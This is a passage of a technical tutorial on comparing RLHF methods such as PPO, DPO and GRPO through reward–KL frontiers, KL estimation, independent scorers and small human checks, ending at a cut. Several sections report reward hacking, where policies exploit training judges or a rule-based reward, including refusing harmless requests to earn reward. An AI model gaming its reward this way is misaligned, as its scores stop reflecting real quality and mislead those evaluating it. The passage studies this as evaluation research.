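At 15 nats, GRPO leads PPO by 0.02. With 500 prompts and a paired standard error of 0.045, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.11, so the two are practically tied. GRPO then lost 0.17 as training continued to 30 nats. Its final deficit therefore reflects when training stopped, and stopping at 15 nats would have changed the ranking. DPO's position is unclear because it has no checkpoint at 15 nats and the other methods have none at 8.

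### Drawing the frontier

The remedy is to compare whole curves:

1. The researcher trains each method several times with different KL coefficients. At least one run should be weakly constrained and long enough for its score to pass its peak.
2. Every run saves checkpoints. In PPO runs without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so evenly spaced checkpoints crowd together at low divergence and thin out at high divergence.
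3. The researcher estimates each checkpoint's KL divergence from the same reference policy, using the same prompts.
4. The held-out scorer scores every checkpoint's responses to the prompt suite.
5. The researcher plots score against KL divergence and marks each method's best score in each narrow band of divergence.

The line through the marked points is the method's *reward–KL frontier*. If one method's frontier lies above another's throughout the range they share, the first method scores better at every distance in that range. If the frontiers cross, the better method depends on how far the policy may move from the starting model.

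The reference SFT policy is a single point at zero distance, while an SFT policy trained further on the preferred responses has its own curve.

As with tuning runs, each method should contribute a similar number of points. Alternatively, the researcher can use validation prompts to pick each method's best checkpoint in each distance band, then plot that checkpoint's score on the prompt suite.

### Estimating the KL divergence

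Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because it sums over every possible response. The usual estimate samples responses from the trained policy and averages the log-ratio:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}\big)=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

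The variance formula assumes one response to each of $n$ independent prompts. If GRPO's log-ratios have a standard deviation of 12 nats, 500 responses give a standard error of $12/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.54 nats. That is precise enough to distinguish a divergence of 15 nats from one of 30, but not from one of 15.5. A single log-ratio can be negative, and so can the average of a few samples, although the true divergence never is.

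Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe a less noisy estimate. At each position in a sampled response, both models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so the divergence between their next-token distributions can be calculated exactly. Adding these values over the response replaces the luck of which token came next with its expected value:

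$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{exact-step}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\Big).$$

This estimate is unbiased, never negative and at least as precise as the simple average. Amini and colleagues tested both estimates on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. With one response per prompt, both averaged 6.76 nats, but the standard deviation was 0.11 for this estimate, compared with 0.16 for the simple average. Matching that precision with the simple average would take about twice as many responses.

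They also tested the formula $u-\log u-1$, which GRPO uses in its penalty, on whole responses. It averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The estimate is unreliable because $u$ becomes enormous on rare responses to which the reference policy assigns far more probability than the trained policy does. GRPO applies the formula to single tokens, where the ratios are less extreme, but *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that its penalty estimates the KL divergence without bias only when the current policy generated the responses. A researcher should therefore estimate the divergence separately for each saved checkpoint instead of copying it from the training log.

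Training logs can also be misleading because some report the average KL per token, while the frontier needs the total per response. Suppose PPO's responses average 250 tokens and GRPO's 600. PPO's 15 nats are then 0.06 per token and GRPO's 30 nats are 0.05, so PPO seems to have moved further, although its total is half of GRPO's. The training objective and the overoptimisation laws both use the total. Since the total tends to grow with response length, it helps to report average length as well.

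The researcher should also sample these responses at $T=1$. At any other temperature, the estimate is wrong unless the researcher recalculates the probabilities at that temperature.

### The sentiment experiment in the DPO paper

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues used this design to compare DPO with PPO. The task was to write a positive continuation of a film review, given its first two to eight tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews and sampled four continuations from this SFT policy for each of 25,000 openings. A ready-made sentiment classifier ranked the four, which gave six preference pairs per opening and 150,000 in all.

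DPO trained on the pairs directly. PPO trained against a reward model fitted to the same pairs, while a second version, PPO-GT, trained against the classifier itself. The other methods were SFT on the preferred continuations and unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The 22 runs covered four target divergences from 3 to 12 nats for PPO and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. Every 100 steps, Rafailov and colleagues measured each policy's average classifier score on test prompts and its KL divergence per response.

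DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence. It beat both PPO with the learnt reward model and PPO with the ground-truth reward (PPO-GT), even after PPO-GT's rewards were normalised and its settings tuned.

This experiment is unusually clean because the reward is known. The classifier's score was the goal by definition, so the classifier's mistakes about sentiment couldn't make the measured reward wrong. For the same reason, using the classifier to label DPO's data and reward PPO-GT isn't a problem.

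DPO's higher reward than PPO-GT at the same KL divergence also shows that PPO-GT's optimisation was imperfect. For a given reward, the reweighted reference policy $\pi^*$ has the highest reward that any policy can reach at its KL divergence. PPO-GT trained on the true reward, so perfect optimisation would have reached that limit, and DPO could not have exceeded it. The result is strong evidence about those PPO runs, but a better implementation or different settings might have closed the gap. It is weak evidence about open-ended requests, where the reward is uncertain and PPO's reward model may generalise better or worse than DPO's implicit one.

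In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) repeated the design to test loss functions that GPT-4 had proposed. They used six values of $\beta$ and averaged each point over ten sets of generations. One of the new losses, DiscoPOP, reached higher reward at lower divergence than DPO when $\beta$ was between 0.025 and 0.1. But DiscoPOP had difficulty converging with $\beta$ at or below 0.01 or at or above 2.5, and their frontiers include only runs that converged. Researchers who exclude failed runs from a frontier should report the number of them beside it.

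### Online and offline training with the same loss

DPO and PPO differ in their losses and in where their training responses come from. To isolate the effect of the response source, Tang and colleagues used IPO for both the online and offline versions in their comparison. A golden preference model labelled the data for both versions and was used to evaluate the results. In the online version, the current policy generated two responses to each prompt, and a proxy preference model was used to choose between them.

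The four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena. The main policies had 770 million parameters. The online runs used one configuration for 4,000 steps, while the offline results pooled runs with three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and two training lengths. Tang and colleagues estimated each KL divergence from 256 prompts with the exact next-token method.

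On all four datasets, both versions' win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. The difference in peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Pooling many configurations should have helped the offline version, which makes the online lead more convincing. All the prompts came from the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lead holds on new prompts.

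Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

*Coverage.* An online run produces more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them and trained the offline version on them. This helped little except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the offline version came much closer to the online one. Replaying the same pairs in their original order is mathematically identical to online training, so the order must matter. Slight shuffling did no harm, which suggests the pairs need only be close to what the policy currently writes. The shuffled pairs also had the proxy's labels, so access to those labels doesn't explain the gap either.

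To test whether the offline policy did worse because its data contained poor responses, Tang and colleagues replaced the data with pairs from the final online policies, which had high win rates, and had the golden model label them. The offline policy became only slightly better than the SFT policy. In a further test, pairs with at least one response from the SFT policy worked better than pairs in which both came from later policies, even when the later policies differed a lot in quality. The policy apparently learns little from good responses if it would rarely write anything like them.

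A policy's implicit reward can also rank pairs of responses. The proxy preference models ranked 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But the online policies, which wrote better responses, did no better than chance on the same pairs. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate. Better ranking alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap between offline and online policies.

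IPO's contrastive loss pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, but offline training made both less likely. Tang and colleagues replaced this loss with SFT on the preferred response in each pair. Online training still generally did better, but on the Chatbot Arena data offline training did about as well, and slightly better at high divergence. With SFT, training on shuffled online data nearly matched online training, so data coverage explains more of the gap than it does with IPO.

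Policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. The larger policies peaked at a similar KL divergence. However, each size had its own SFT policy, so the distances are not strictly comparable.

The remaining explanation is on-policy sampling itself, in which the policy learns from responses it is currently likely to write. The evidence for this is good with IPO and weaker with the SFT loss. Tang and colleagues expect the result to extend to other algorithms, but they did not train PPO or GRPO and did not equalise compute.

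### Is KL divergence a fair common budget?

Tang and colleagues treat KL divergence as a common budget for all algorithms, and credit Gao and colleagues for the setting. But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms, because PPO used far more of it than best-of-$n$ in their experiments. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the starting policy because its divergence grows only with $\log n$, while PPO updates the policy repeatedly, each time starting from the previous update. Best-of-$n$ would need an $n$ of about 8.9 million to reach the 15 nats of the PPO policy in the example.

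They give two more general reasons. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as always preferring one synonym to another, which adds divergence without raising any score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a lot with very little divergence.

In an idealised model, Aouad and colleagues show that a divergence of $K$ nats allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A gain of 0.60 standard deviations therefore needs at least $0.60^2/2$, or 0.18 nats. In the invented example, PPO used 15 nats for that gain, more than 80 times the minimum. The comparison illustrates that KL divergence limits the possible gain but doesn't measure how much effort went into raising the reward.

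Both positions are therefore reasonable, because they answer different questions. A frontier can show that one method's policies score higher than another's at the same distance from the SFT policy. This is useful if the developer wants to keep the SFT policy's style and abilities, or if both methods were trained to trade reward against divergence, as DPO and PPO with a KL penalty are. A frontier can't show that two policies at 15 nats have been optimised equally, or that the method whose score peaks at a lower divergence is more prone to overoptimisation. When a PPO or GRPO run has no KL penalty, nothing in the objective rewards low divergence, so a low frontier is not evidence of a poor optimiser.

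Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy reward model's score as an alternative measure of optimisation, since the algorithm optimises it directly. PPO and best-of-$n$ looked more alike on that axis than on KL divergence, though not identical. The proxy score suits a comparison of PPO with GRPO when both use the same training reward model, but it is less suitable for DPO, which may never have optimised it. Plotting the held-out score against both KL divergence and the proxy score takes no extra training, and a lead that appears on both plots doesn't depend on the choice of axis.

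### Recent frontiers, including GRPO

Different algorithms can have overlapping frontiers. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a method that learns the value of each next token, and varies the KL coefficient for both on a summarisation and a dialogue dataset. On held-out prompts, the two methods reached very similar rewards at each divergence, and the paper attributes most of the remaining differences to noise.

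In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) modified PPO to penalise divergence from a mixture of the starting policy and the current one. On a helpfulness dataset, the modified versions had better frontiers of reward against divergence than standard PPO. Their lead grew at higher divergence, so a comparison at a few nats would have understated it. A separate judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, preferred the two modified versions to standard PPO in 59% and 60% of comparisons on 1,000 test prompts, which makes it less likely that they improved only on the training reward model's scores.

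Methods like this one change the policy from which the penalty measures drift. TR-DPO, a DPO variant included in the frontiers of *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), does the same by updating its reference policy during training. So the horizontal axis has to show distance from the original SFT policy for every method, whatever reference each one used in training.

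Changing how the training code estimates the KL gradient can move a frontier. Amini and colleagues trained 18 policies with the simple estimate and 18 with the exact next-token one, using the same REINFORCE-style algorithm and a range of KL coefficients. They computed one frontier from all 36. Policies trained with the exact estimate made up 76% of its points, and 95% of those below 5 nats. Both shares were significant in a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the method labels to measure how often chance would produce a share that large. The same test would suit a comparison of PPO with GRPO, though a gap between any two algorithms may come from a detail of the code.

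There is less evidence on GRPO itself. In *Beyond Importance Sampling*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) plot reward against KL divergence for PPO, GRPO, DPO and their own method, RGPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset with three seeds. RGPO ended with 16% less divergence than PPO and 53% less than GRPO, so GRPO's divergence was about 1.8 times PPO's. RGPO also had the highest reward of the three online methods, 14.8% above PPO's, but that percentage is hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

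The plot has one point per method, so it shows where each run ended, not what each algorithm can do at a given distance. GRPO might have matched or beaten PPO at PPO's divergence, as it does in the invented example, or it might have been behind all along. Scoring GRPO's earlier checkpoints would help settle this, as would a few more runs with a stronger penalty.

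## Checking the ranking with independent scorers and people

In the invented four-policy example, the held-out scorer ranked GRPO's final checkpoint below PPO and DPO. The scorer might be right, or it might penalise something harmless in GRPO's responses, and its scores alone aren't enough to tell which. A second scorer can help if its mistakes differ from the first scorer's.

### What makes a second scorer independent

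Two scorers are more likely to make different mistakes if they differ in four respects:

- **Preference data.** Labellers' habits carry over into every reward model fitted to their choices.
- **Base model family.** Reward models inherit values and stylistic tastes from pretraining.
- **Developer.** A developer may reuse the same data filters and labelling prompts from one model to the next.
- **Format.** One scorer can be a conventional reward model and the other a language-model judge that follows written instructions. Two judges need different instructions as well as different weights, because a shared rubric can give them the same blind spots.

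The second scorer should differ in these ways from both the training reward model and the first held-out scorer. Even then, they may share a bias. Many people like long, confident answers, so two reward models fitted to separate sets of human choices can both learn to overrate them.

Reward models can share a strong bias. Liu and colleagues tested five of them on 1,000 style-conflict pairs, in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. One model built on Qwen3 was right on 22.9% of the pairs, and one built on Mistral was right on 20.3%. The two must therefore have been wrong together on at least 57% of the pairs, and when they agreed, they were wrong at least 79% of the time. Agreement is better evidence on ordinary responses, but if PPO writes longer answers than DPO, two scorers like these could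 both favour PPO just because its answers are longer.

Agreement between two scorers is weaker evidence when they share a bias. Suppose each scorer picks the worse of two policies 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If half of each scorer's errors come from a shared bias, this falls to about 86%. If they share all their errors, it falls to 80%, the same as for one scorer alone.

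### A procedure for using several scorers

1. Before seeing any results, the researcher chooses two or three scorers and writes down which comparison matters most.
2. People label a sample of response pairs from the actual policies, and the researcher checks each scorer against these labels.
3. Every scorer scores every policy's responses to the whole prompt suite.
4. The researcher reports how far the rankings agree, both overall and for each pair of policies.
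5. The researcher reads the responses on which the scorers disagree most.

Choosing the scorers in advance matters because, when two policies are close, a researcher who chooses after seeing the results can easily find a scorer that ranks their preferred policy higher. If the two policies are equally good and each of five independent scorers is equally likely to rank either one higher, there is a 97% chance that at least one scorer will rank the researcher's preferred policy higher.

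The labelled sample has to include responses from every policy in the comparison, not only the SFT policy. The researcher should calculate accuracy separately for each pair of policies and each direction of preference, because unequal accuracy in the two directions biases the win rate.

The usual measure of overall agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

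where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of policy $i$ and $n$ is the number of policies. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the four-policy example, the training reward model ranks GRPO, PPO, DPO and SFT in that order, and the held-out scorer ranks them PPO, DPO, GRPO and SFT. The squared differences sum to 6, so $\rho$ is 0.4.

With only four policies, the rank correlation between scorers can be misleading. Two scorers that both put SFT last but order the other three at random have an average correlation of 0.6, even though they agree only on SFT's position, which was not in doubt. It is more informative to list the six pairs of policies with each scorer's estimated difference and its confidence interval.

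To find the strongest disagreements, the researcher can compute the difference between two policies' scores on each prompt under each scorer, put the differences on a common scale, and sort the prompts by the gap between the scorers. Reading the top 50 alongside 50 random prompts helps distinguish a real pattern from an accident. If most of the top 50 involve long lists or refusals, the researcher can investigate how the scorers treat them.

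### AlpacaFarm: the same methods with simulated and human feedback

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the main historical test of automatic scoring against people. It ran two versions of the same process, one in which simulated annotators labelled the preference pairs and judged the resulting policies, and one in which crowdworkers did both. All the trained methods started from a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. The final test measured win rates against OpenAI's Davinci003 on 805 instructions from five public test sets.

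The 13 simulated annotators were OpenAI models with varied prompts, examples and batch sizes. Dubois and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency, but left this noise out of the final evaluation.

| System | Simulated training and judging (%) | Human training and judging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | – |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
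| Expert iteration (SFT on best-of-$n$ outputs) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Further SFT on preferred responses | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.98, but that includes models that Dubois and colleagues did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, which are so far apart that almost any judge would order them correctly. For the trained methods alone, the correlation was 0.94. Six of the trained systems in the table have both results, and only the two SFT models, trained on 10,000 and 52,000 demonstrations, swap ranks. With six systems, a rough 95% interval around 0.94 is about 0.55 to 0.99.

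Rank correlation also does not measure the size of the differences. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points over the 10,000-demonstration SFT model in simulation but only 1.4 points with people.

The correlation is between the results of policies trained on simulated labels and those of different policies trained on human labels. It therefore supports using simulation to choose a method and then retraining that method on human feedback, but it does not show that people agree with the simulated annotators about a particular policy. When people judged the best PPO policy trained on simulated feedback, its win rate was 43%, slightly below the SFT model's 44%, although PPO had led SFT by ten points in simulation. The same 13 simulated annotators had labelled the training data and judged the results in simulation, so the simulated scores probably included gains from exploiting their mistakes.

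The study also found overoptimisation. With human feedback and with the noisy simulated annotators, win rates rose and then fell as the policies' reward model scores increased. With a single GPT-4 prompt as both labeller and judge, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. That GPT-4 prompt agreed with human majority votes about as often as one person did, but its labels were far more consistent. A held-out human label differed from the majority of three other human labels 35% of the time, while the same comparison among GPT-4 labels gave 10%. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate and so easier to overoptimise. A judge can therefore match people well on individual responses and still be a poor guide to how long to train.

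The 0.98 correlation is weak evidence that automatic judges rank current models as people would. The study used fairly simple, single-turn instructions, every trained policy came from LLaMA 7B, and the simulated annotators were much stronger than the policies they judged. A researcher testing a leading model may have no stronger judge available. The study also has no human result for DPO and predates GRPO, so it can't show whether automatic judges and people would rank PPO, DPO and GRPO the same way.

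### Does a reward model's benchmark score predict its usefulness?

Researchers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues tested whether this accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is in practice.

Reward models with higher benchmark scores also tend to choose better responses in best-of-$n$ sampling. One study used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from one SFT policy, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87.

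For PPO, the benchmark was useful only for identifying poor reward models. In the PPO runs with 17 reward models mentioned earlier, the starting policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a DPO version scored 60.3. Suitable reward models all produced PPO policies at about the DPO level, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

The lineage mismatch noted earlier mattered more. Reward models built on Llama Instruct instead of the Tülu line often failed to improve the policy, and trying a second KL coefficient did not eliminate the difference. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the reward model itself. All 17 reward models used the policy's tokenizer,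 so the experiment does not cover more distant mismatches.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and checked it against human votes on trained policies. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each of the nine resulting datasets, then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes.

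The best policy's rating was 38 points above the original Llama's, so it would win about 55% of comparisons with the original. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, including the one trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The ratings have margins of error of about ten points, so those four may be no worse than the original, but the ratings show no sign that they improved.

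A reward model's accuracy on individual human preferences predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. With nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues compared many metrics and categories, so the highest correlation is probably somewhat inflated. They used only DPO and one base model, and they warn that different qualities in a reward model may matter for PPO.

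How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots had almost no relation to how well it trained a policy. Since a final scorer has to rank policies, it needs different qualities from a good training reward model.

A judge's prompt also affects how well it ranks policies. In Frick and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 67% of individual votes with an Arena-Hard-style prompt and 65% with an AlpacaEval-style one. The correlation between its ranking of the 20 chatbots and people's ranking was 0.97 with the first prompt and 0.85 with the second. A judge with modest accuracy can rank policies well because many of its errors average out, but these chatbots differed much more than four policies from one checkpoint are likely to. Benchmark scores are reasonable for shortlisting scorers, but the final choice should depend on their independence and their accuracy on the policies' own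 responses.

### How recent studies use a second judge

Studies from 2026 use a second judge to track a policy through training, find the failures that a reward encourages, and measure particular biases.

*Tracking a policy during training.* In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments described earlier, the training judge and the stronger held-out judge graded the same responses every 20 steps. The medical test used 1,000 prompts from a separate benchmark, and the science test used 368 prompts absent from the training data. For the standard medical policy, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

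In their criterion-level results, the standard 8-billion-parameter science policy at step 600 met 89.5% of the criteria according to the training judge and 46.0% according to the stronger one. The training judge alone counted 43.4% of the criteria as met, and the stronger judge alone counted 0.1%. A stricter judge would produce the same one-sided pattern even if the policy had not exploited the training judge, so the widening gap between the two judges' scores is better evidence of exploitation.

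Training runs still need to be repeated even when the second judge is good. Yang and colleagues ran most settings once. In one medical setting that they repeated, with 4-billion-parameter policies, dropping about half the criteria gave an average score of 26.2% from the stronger judge in one run and 23.1% in another. The standard policy scored 23.2%, so the three-point improvement appeared only in the first run.

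*Finding failures that the reward encourages.* Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, using rewards based on simple rules. A separate judge labelled a response as hacked if, for example, it refused a harmless request or ignored the question. The study compares two rates:

$$\text{RHR}=P(\text{hacked}),\qquad \text{NRFR}=P\big(\text{hacked}\mid r(y_{\text{RL}})>r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big).$$

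The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the percentage of all the trained policy's responses that are hacked. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the percentage hacked among only those responses that the training reward scores above the SFT policy's response to the same prompt. Suppose 136 of 320 responses are hacked, so RHR is 42.5%. If the trained policy's response scores higher on 200 prompts and 110 of those responses are hacked, NRFR is 55%. Hacking is then more common among the responses that the reward scores as improvements than among all responses.

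NRFR was higher than RHR in several settings. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures, but the measure does not fully establish this, because the SFT response to the same prompt might also have been hacked. A more direct test would be to label both responses and count the prompts where only the trained policy's response is hacked.

They also compared three algorithms under an extreme reward that gave five points for one exact refusal phrase. GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53% across model sizes, while RLOO's was 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a GRPO variant, fell from 67.2% with 2 billion parameters to 45.5% with 8 billion. This reward makes exploitation unusually easy, so these rates are weak evidence of how often hacking occurs in ordinary training.

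The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was not very independent because it came from the same family as the policies. For pairwise scoring, its prompt always showed the SFT response first and labelled both responses, identifying which one came from the trained policy. Hiding the labels and switching the order would have made the evidence stronger.

*Measuring particular biases.* Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train policies against a Mistral-based reward model and against a version edited to reduce its biases. Claude Sonnet 5, which differed from the reward model in developer and format, rated quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy separately. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on the original reward model raised its quality rating only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10, while its verbosity score rose from 0.53 to 0.74. With the edited reward model, quality was 4.53 and verbosity 0.58. For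 a Llama policy, the two reward models produced almost identical quality, 4.02 and 4.01, but the edited one again produced less verbosity and sycophancy. Unlike a single overall score, separate ratings like these can show why two scorers disagree.

### Errors in the judges themselves

Language-model judges can favour a response because of its position. If a judge picked the first response on 20% of prompts regardless of quality, two equally good policies would get win rates of 60% and 40% when one always came first. The remedy is to run the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a tie if its choice changes. Randomising the order, as Frick and colleagues did for their correctness tests, also removes the average advantage and takes half as many calls, but it leaves more noise.

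Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score may also help. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, had a judge rate the quality of 54 code directories from 1 to 5. When the judge had to explain its reasoning first, exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi's explanation is that judges otherwise choose a score and then justify it. However, the improvement is only five directories, or three compared with the original instructions, which had reached 46.3%. Asking for reasons first is sensible and easy, but this is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

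Wahi also found that calibration may not carry over to new data. A judge tuned on 15 directories reached 80% agreement on them, but the same prompt reached only 51.9% on all 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of this drop may come from the reference ratings, because people rated the 15 directories and a language model rated the other 39. Either way, a researcher who adjusts a judge's instructions should measure its accuracy on labelled responses not used in the adjustment.

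Some scoring errors happen because superficial signs of quality mislead the judge. One of Wahi's judges gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, even though the program never released memory and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. A second judge may make the same mistake, so people need to check some of the responses.

### A small blinded human check

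A useful human check can be quite small:

1. The researcher draws 200 to 400 prompts at random from the suite for the most important pair of policies.
2. Raters see the two responses in random order, without policy names or scores, and may choose a tie.
3. Three people rate each pair independently, using written instructions that cover correctness as well as overall preference.
4. The researcher adds about 100 prompts on which the scorers disagree and analyses them separately.

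The random prompts give an estimate of the overall win rate. The disagreement prompts show which scorer is more reliable when the scorers disagree, but including them in the win rate would bias it. If people side with one scorer on 70 of 100 disagreement prompts, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 61% to 79%, which is good evidence that this scorer is more reliable on such prompts.

Dubois and colleagues gave 34 crowdworkers a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' answers more than 70% of the time. Judging one policy on all 805 instructions cost $242, or about 30 cents per comparison. At that rate, rating 400 pairs three times each would cost about $360. Judging medical or legal answers requires experts, who charge far more.

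Even careful raters disagree. In the same study, one person matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time, so a scorer that agrees with people 65% of the time may be about as reliable as an individual rater. People also have biases. Crowdworkers preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy to ChatGPT, probably because ChatGPT had instructions to keep its answers short. Raters should therefore have time to check facts, and the researcher should report response lengths alongside the raters' choices.

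A small sample can't reliably show which of two closely matched models is better. With 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around a win rate near 50% extends about seven points either side. Detecting a true win rate of 54% with 80% power takes about 1,200 pairs, even if the raters make no mistakes.

### What to conclude when scorers disagree

Suppose the training reward model ranks GRPO first, but two independent scorers rank it below PPO. If people then prefer PPO's response on 58% of 400 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is 53% to 63%. The researcher can conclude that this PPO checkpoint is better than this GRPO checkpoint on these prompts, and that GRPO's training reward overstated its quality.

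If the independent scorers disagree with each other, reading the responses may show why. One scorer might give higher scores to detailed answers and the other to brief ones. Both rankings can then be correct for different users, and the researcher should report them separately. If one scorer has plainly given higher scores to padding or false confidence, the researcher can use the labelled disagreement sample to justify giving that scorer less weight, but should still report its scores.

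Averaging the scorers or taking a majority vote can resolve the conflict wrongly, because two scorers with the same bias will outvote a third that is right. If the human result is also close to 50%, the order of the two policies is unresolved. The researcher can still report that both beat SFT if all the independent scorers and the raters agree.

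## What published comparisons found and why they disagree

Published comparisons rank the same algorithms in opposite orders. On HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, *Back to Basics* found PPO 30 percentage points behind DPO, while *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found PPO ahead. Both results come from Llama models with about 7 billion parameters.

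### Two rankings from one dataset

*Back to Basics* trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, and Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on HH. For each pairing of model and dataset, all the online methods used the same reward model, which was initialized from the SFT checkpoint.

The paper evaluated greedy responses to 1,000 test prompts in two ways. The training reward model scored the online methods only, so DPO has no result on that measure. GPT-4 then compared every method's responses, including DPO's, with reference responses. These are the GPT-4 win rates:

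| Method | TL;DR, Pythia (%) | HH, Pythia (%) | HH, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO came first in all three settings. With four responses per prompt, it led PPO by 10 to 32 points, far more than sampling error could explain. With Llama, it led DPO by only 2.2 points, about one standard error if the pairing of prompts is ignored, so those two are practically tied.

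The Llama PPO policy's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, and an answer of about a dozen words is rarely very helpful. The win rates are not corrected for length. PPO also earned less reward on the test prompts than RLOO, REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient, so its poor result is more likely due to weak optimisation than to exploitation of the reward model.

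The final win rates come from the checkpoint with the highest test reward, so the test prompts and the training reward model both influenced the choice of checkpoint. The paper acknowledges that it did not study overoptimisation.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH and scored the results with an OpenAssistant reward model they had not used in training. The SFT policy scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO generates new responses between rounds of training and labels them with a learnt reward model.

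GPT-4 also compared PPO with DPO on 100 prompts, seeing each pair of responses in both orders. PPO won 42 and lost 30, with 28 ties. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time. Human raters gave PPO 45 wins and 29 losses, for which the same figure is about 8%. Both results favour PPO, but 100 prompts are too few to confirm its lead. The reward scores show a larger gap, but they have no error bars and come from a single scorer.

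### Tuning changes PPO's rank

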